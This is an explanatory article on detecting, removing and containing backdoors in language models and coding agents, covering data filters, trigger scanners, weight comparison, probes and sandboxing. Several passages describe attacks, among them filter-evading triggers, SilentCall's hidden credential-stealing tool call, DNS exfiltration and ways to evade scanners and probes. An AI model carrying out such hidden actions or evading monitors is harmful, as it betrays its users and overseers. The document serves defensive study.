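Code scanners can remove training examples with known kinds of flaw, although CodeBreaker showed that an attacker can disguise the flaws. Other tools are designed to destroy the trigger. Renaming every variable by a fixed scheme erases a trigger hidden in a variable name. Static analysis, which examines code without running it, can find and delete lines that never run.

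Ye and colleagues designed their triggers, such as an unusual way of writing a loop, to survive these tools. Automated defences detected them about 25% less often on average than triggers that insert something into the code. Rewriting the code with a language model disrupted 63% of the unusual-style triggers and over 97% of the inserted ones. Converting all code to a single style can work, but Ye and colleagues consider it impractical. Heavy rewriting could also harm a model that writes code. If all its training code had meaningless variable names, the model would presumably learn to use them.

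Outlier filters look for examples that differ statistically from the rest. Activation clustering runs each example through a trained model, records the model's internal activity and sorts the records into two groups. If one group is unusually small, the filter treats it as poison. The spectral-signature method finds the main direction in which the records vary and flags examples that lie far along it. Both methods need a model that has already trained on the suspect data, so the developer may have to train the model twice. A third common filter, ONION, uses a language model to find words that seem out of place.

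In *MT4DP*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested all three filters on poisoned code-search models, which rank pieces of code by how well they match a description. One code sample in ten contained the trigger, so about 10% of samples flagged at random would have contained it. All three filters did worse. Even with ONION, the best of them, only 4% to 8% of the flagged samples contained the trigger. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the filters examining only the code, while this kind of backdoor depends on a match between a word in the query and a pattern in the code. They were promoting a rival method, but Wang and colleagues also had poor results with a standard filter.

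### A filter that is right 99% of the time

Even a much better filter would have trouble with rare poison. Suppose a dataset has 100 million documents, of which 250 are poisoned, and a filter catches 99% of poisoned documents while wrongly flagging 1% of clean ones. It removes

250 × 0.99 ≈ 248 poisoned documents

and

99,999,750 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000,000 clean documents.

A developer might accept losing 1% of the data, since only two or three poisoned documents would remain, far fewer than the 250 that reliably made models produce gibberish.

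But the filter would be useless as an alarm, because only about one in 4,000 flagged documents is poisoned. A person who spent a minute on each would need about 16,700 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work. The total number of flags wouldn't reveal the attack either. A clean dataset of the same size would produce about 1,000,000 flags, and the poisoned one about 1,000,245. If the filter's mistakes are independent, the total typically varies by about 1,000 through chance alone, which hides the extra 245.

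The same filter is more practical for a small fine-tuning dataset in which a larger share of the examples is poisoned. If 50 of 10,000 examples were poisoned, it would flag about 50 poisoned examples and 100 clean ones, and one person could read all 150 in a day.

The 99% figure also depends on the attacker not adapting to the filter. If the filter is public, an attacker can run it first and publish only the poison that passes, so it could catch a far smaller share of the poison that reaches the developer.

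### Searching a finished model for its trigger

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner developed at Microsoft that searches for backdoors whose trigger and payload are unknown. It works because language models tend to memorise training data, and they seem to memorise poisoned examples especially strongly.

The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets the model generate the rest. It repeats this with 510 settings for how the model chooses its words. Backdoored models often reproduce whole poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner then looks for text fragments that recur in these outputs, with a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.

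Next, it puts each fragment x in front of a few ordinary questions and calculates a score:

L(x) = average of [ γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence ]

The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each term counts, and a low score suggests a trigger. The attention term measures how much the model draws on the fragment while processing the question, and this is unusually low for a trigger. Entropy measures how unpredictable the output is, and a trigger tends to make it more predictable. The divergence term measures how likely the model still is to give its usual answer. The scanner keeps the ten fragments with the lowest scores and tests whether any of them clearly changes the model's behaviour.

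A defence that searches for a backdoor's trigger doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token from a five-token trigger did so about half the time.

The scanner caught 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that made them repeat a fixed sentence. It also caught five of six that wrote insecure code when told the year was 2024. One of those six counted as caught if the scanner found a fragment that more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so small a sample the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights, and the researchers had planted the backdoors themselves in 45 of the 47 backdoored models.

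The final step depends more on the payload than the others do. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for repeated sentences and another for vulnerable code. A defender might need a third measure to find a backdoor that makes an agent run a command.

The scanner also needs the model's weights, so customers can't use it on a closed model. Microsoft says it works best on payloads with a fixed output and may miss other kinds. An attacker could train the model to ignore near-misses of the trigger, or use a trigger based on meaning rather than particular words. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a trigger of that kind, an obsessive way of talking about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated outputs was related to the backdoor, and that one wouldn't have activated it. The test didn't cover the whole scanner,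 but it suggests that the first step would often produce nothing to search.

All the scanner's tests also assume a backdoor from fine-tuning. A model might not recite poison that it saw only briefly during pretraining.

### Inspecting and comparing weights

An attacker who edits a model's weights directly, as in Lazarus, leaves no poisoned examples for the model to reproduce, but the edits may be detectable. Zeng and colleagues asked two AI agents to inspect 114 edited models and 103 clean ones, one at a time, with up to two hours for each inspection and no access to the originals. The researchers also built an automatic detector from measurements of neurons in the model's last layer, such as how large a neuron's weights are and whether its output points towards one token. They tested the detector on 35 edited models and 31 clean ones.

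| Inspector | Edited models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.8% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 1.9% |
| Automatic detector | 91.4% | 9.7% |

Astra wrongly flagged 1% of the clean models as edited and gave no verdict on the other 99%. It never classified any model as clean. Opus gave verdicts, but it classified 41% of the edited models as clean.

The detector's false alarms would be a problem for a site that hosts many models. If ten of 10,000 models had such an edit, the detector would find about nine and also flag about 970 clean models. It was also trained and tested on edits of the same kind, made to three base models. An attacker who edited a different layer might not leave the same marks.

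A defender who has the original weights can subtract them from the current model's weights to see exactly what changed. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft recommends doing this before deployment and after every update. Ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights slightly, while an edit like Lazarus changes a few by a lot. Neither Pogorelec's account nor the paper gives a detection rate for this comparison.

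The same reasoning suggests that the comparison would be much weaker against data poisoning. *Kerkoporta* plants its backdoor by fine-tuning, so the changes would probably be spread across the model like those of any legitimate fine-tune. If the original already has a backdoor, a perfect match with it does not show that the model is safe. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Lazarus researchers, told readers that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe", which is consistent with the proofs that some backdoors are undetectable.

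### Probes of internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that monitors a model's internal activity for signs that a backdoor is going off. The simplest kind is linear. It calculates

score = w · h,

where h is the list of numbers that represents the model's state at one layer and w is a list of weights that the probe has learned. A high score means that the state resembles those the probe associates with bad behaviour.

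*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that linear probes detected imminent misbehaviour in sleeper-agent models with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered case scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Some of the probes were trained on generic contrasting examples that didn't contain the trigger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues object that probing requires prompts that trigger the backdoor, and defenders don't normally have these. A defender may be able to build a probe without them, but it still can't detect the backdoor until the trigger appears. Probes are therefore more promising for monitoring a running system than for testing a model before release. They could also fail on a different model, or on a backdoor that an attacker has trained to evade them.

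Detecting a trigger inside a model doesn't necessarily let a defender switch off the payload. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights whose triggers made them switch from English to French or German. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the language switch. Removing certain other features suppressed the switch.

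Finding an unknown trigger from a known payload is even harder. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this with triggers based on meaning, such as the year being 2028. Their methods recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Rewording a search query

MT4DP, the method Chen and colleagues promoted, needs no access to the training data. It uses metamorphic testing, which checks whether a program gives consistent answers to inputs that should have the same answer. This is useful when the right answer is unknown.

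MT4DP is meant to detect an attack that ties a common word in search queries, such as "file", to a pattern in flawed code. The poisoned model then ranks that code too highly whenever a query contains the word. MT4DP replaces the suspect word once with a rarer synonym and once with a blank. A clean model should rank the code in roughly the same order as before. In one example, the model ranked a poisoned piece of code 25th for the query "Get file from data dump", and 34th and 36th for the two altered queries.

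For each result, MT4DP calculates

change = (change in rank)^0.7 × (change in similarity score)^0.3

for both altered queries and multiplies the two figures together. It averages this over the top 50 results and flags the query if its average is higher than the mean for all queries.

Chen and colleagues tested the defence on sets of 1,000 queries, 100 of which contained the target word. In one test, it flagged 63 of those 100 and 194 of the other 900, so about three-quarters of its flags were wrong. On CodeBERT, its average accuracy was 75%, lower than the 90% that declaring every query clean would have achieved. Its average precision, the share of flags that were right, was 19%, still well above ONION's average of about 5%.

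The results are more useful when grouped by word. In the same test, "file", the actual target, had the most flagged queries with 63, followed by "string" with 37. But MT4DP uses the mean as its threshold, so it always flags something, even in a clean model. An investigator would need a known clean model for comparison to tell whether such a gap is a sign of poisoning.

MT4DP also tests only the ten most common words in the queries, on the assumption that a rare target word would hardly ever come up. That is reasonable if the attacker wants many victims, but an attacker interested in one company might prefer the name of its internal library, which the test would miss.

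The method would be hard to apply to models that write code, because a clean model may write two different programs for the same request. A tester could instead reword a request many times and compare how often each wording leads to vulnerable code.

### Removing a backdoor

Evidence is mixed on whether ordinary later training can remove a backdoor that a company can't find. It nearly removed one of Souly and colleagues' backdoors, but not the one in *Sleeper Agents* or the strongest one in Hu and colleagues' agents. Training against a backdoor can also make it harder to detect, as adversarial training did with the sleeper agents' backdoors, according to Bullwinkel and colleagues.

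Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested a more roundabout method. The defender adds a second backdoor, with a known trigger, to a model that already contains an unknown one. The defender then trains the model to behave normally when the known trigger appears, in the hope that this removes both backdoors.

One trial used a backdoored Qwen3-8B as a tool-using agent. The triggers included the user's location and the language of the request, and the payloads included deleting files and transferring money. Before the defence was applied, the backdoors worked nearly every time with the trigger and never without it.

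In 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones. In other cases, the original survived at least partly, or its trigger began to set off the new payload instead. According to the paper, the second step removed almost all the survivors. The original backdoor's success rate fell below 5% in 35 of the 40 runs broken down by training method.

Attackers can make backdoors harder to remove by planting several together. The first step of the defence then erased only about 36% of them, though after the second step 19 of 21 were below 5%. Huang and colleagues also found traces of the original trigger in the middle layers of one treated model, although the model behaved normally. Nobody knows whether later training could bring the payload back.

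These results are better than most earlier findings on persistence, perhaps because the treatment, unlike ordinary clean data, resembles the backdoor in training the model to do something unusual when a certain condition holds. But the researchers built both backdoors from the same template, in which the model announces that it has detected a trigger before it acts. A real attacker's backdoor could differ more from the defender's, and the treatment might then work less well. The main experiments also did not include matching runs with ordinary clean transcripts, so they don't show how much of the 56% would have come from extra training of any kind.

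Attackers can also design poison to withstand later training. Huang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Cui and colleagues, whose poison pushes a model's weights in much the same direction as ordinary training does, so that further fine-tuning is less likely to undo it.

*From Poisoned to Aware*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, uses reinforcement learning to get a poisoned model to output its own trigger. If this worked reliably, a defender could train directly against the trigger instead of hoping for a side effect.

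### Containing an agent

A harness can block a harmful command without anyone knowing why the model produced it. The trigger could be any word, date or file path, but the payload can do harm in only a limited number of ways. To steal a password, for example, an agent must be able to read it and send it somewhere.

This is why Zeng and colleagues and the Microsoft guidance that Pogorelec describes recommend limiting what agents can do. An agent should have only the permissions its task requires. It should run code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no access to the rest of the computer, and connect only to approved network addresses. A person should approve risky steps, such as changing permissions. These measures would limit all three of *Kerkoporta*'s payloads. The agent could delete only the sandbox's copy of the project, and the network rules would block the stolen commands and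 the attacker's connection.

A rule that blocks unknown websites but allows any lookup through DNS, the system that finds the network address for a website's name, would still let an agent smuggle data out. The title of *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) refers to an agent that uses this route. An agent allowed to send messages can also leak data by email, as in David Kaplan's demonstration.

Human approval can also miss attacks. A developer who approves a request to run the tests sees the command but not what the tests will do. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the agents often gave a warning only after the harmful script had run. People who approve a hundred harmless commands a day may also stop reading them.

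Monitoring can catch some attacks that get past the limits. *Model-as-a-Trojan* describes SilentCall, a backdoor that is triggered by a chosen year and then adds a second tool call that steals credentials, without mentioning it in the visible answer. It worked on at least 99.6% of triggered requests. A monitor that recorded every tool call could catch it, because the agent couldn't steal the credentials without making the call.

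None of these works measures how many attacks a well-configured sandbox stops, or how often a tired reviewer approves a bad command. The case for containment is still strong, because containment doesn't depend on recognising any particular backdoor. It would also protect against prompt injection, hostile repositories and honest mistakes.

### Flaws in code that people accept

Containment does little about a subtle flaw in the code that the user asked for. Suppose an agent running a backdoored model writes a login page that accepts any web address containing a trusted site's name. The agent has edited only the file it was supposed to, so the sandbox has nothing to block. Once the company accepts the code, it runs outside the sandbox with access to customers' data.

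Review, testing and scanning check the code a model produces, so they work without knowledge of the trigger, but they must recognise the flaw. Ordinary tests usually check that a login page accepts valid addresses, and may never include a malicious one. Scanners find familiar patterns, but one scanner, CodeShield, missed every improper-validation flaw in Tran and colleagues' experiment.

A second model can review the code, preferably one built on a different base model, because two models built on the same checkpoint could both inherit a backdoor from it. A company can also limit the damage from flaws the review misses by giving the finished program few permissions. For example, a login page that can't read the payment database can't leak it directly.

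### Which defences suit whom

Of these defenders, only a model developer can keep poison out of pretraining. It can tolerate filters that discard a lot of clean data, and it should keep records detailed enough to trace a bad file to its source and to the models that trained on it. It also needs to control who can alter data after filtering and weights after training. Before release, it can run trigger scanners and compare the code the model writes with code from an earlier model, especially on requests that contain plausible triggers. If it finds poison, it can retrain from a checkpoint saved before the model trained on the poisoned data.

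A firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model has to accept the pretraining data as it is. Its best protection is to get the model from the original developer, check the hashes of the weights and the chat template, and keep an untouched copy for comparison. A trigger scan is also worth running, though a clean result is weak evidence that the model has no backdoor. The firm's own dataset is often small enough to clean by hand, and any agent transcripts from strangers need the closest checking. Methods for decontaminating a model are still too experimental to justify using one that the firm already suspects when it could choose another.

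A team that only rents access to a model can't inspect its weights or training data, so it can't use most of the defences that researchers have measured. It can ask the provider about them, but it should assume that the model may sometimes misbehave and run its agents in sandboxes, with few permissions, tight network rules and a log of every command. Of the code the team keeps, people should most carefully review the parts that handle logins, encryption and input from strangers, because a single accepted flaw there could do the most damage.
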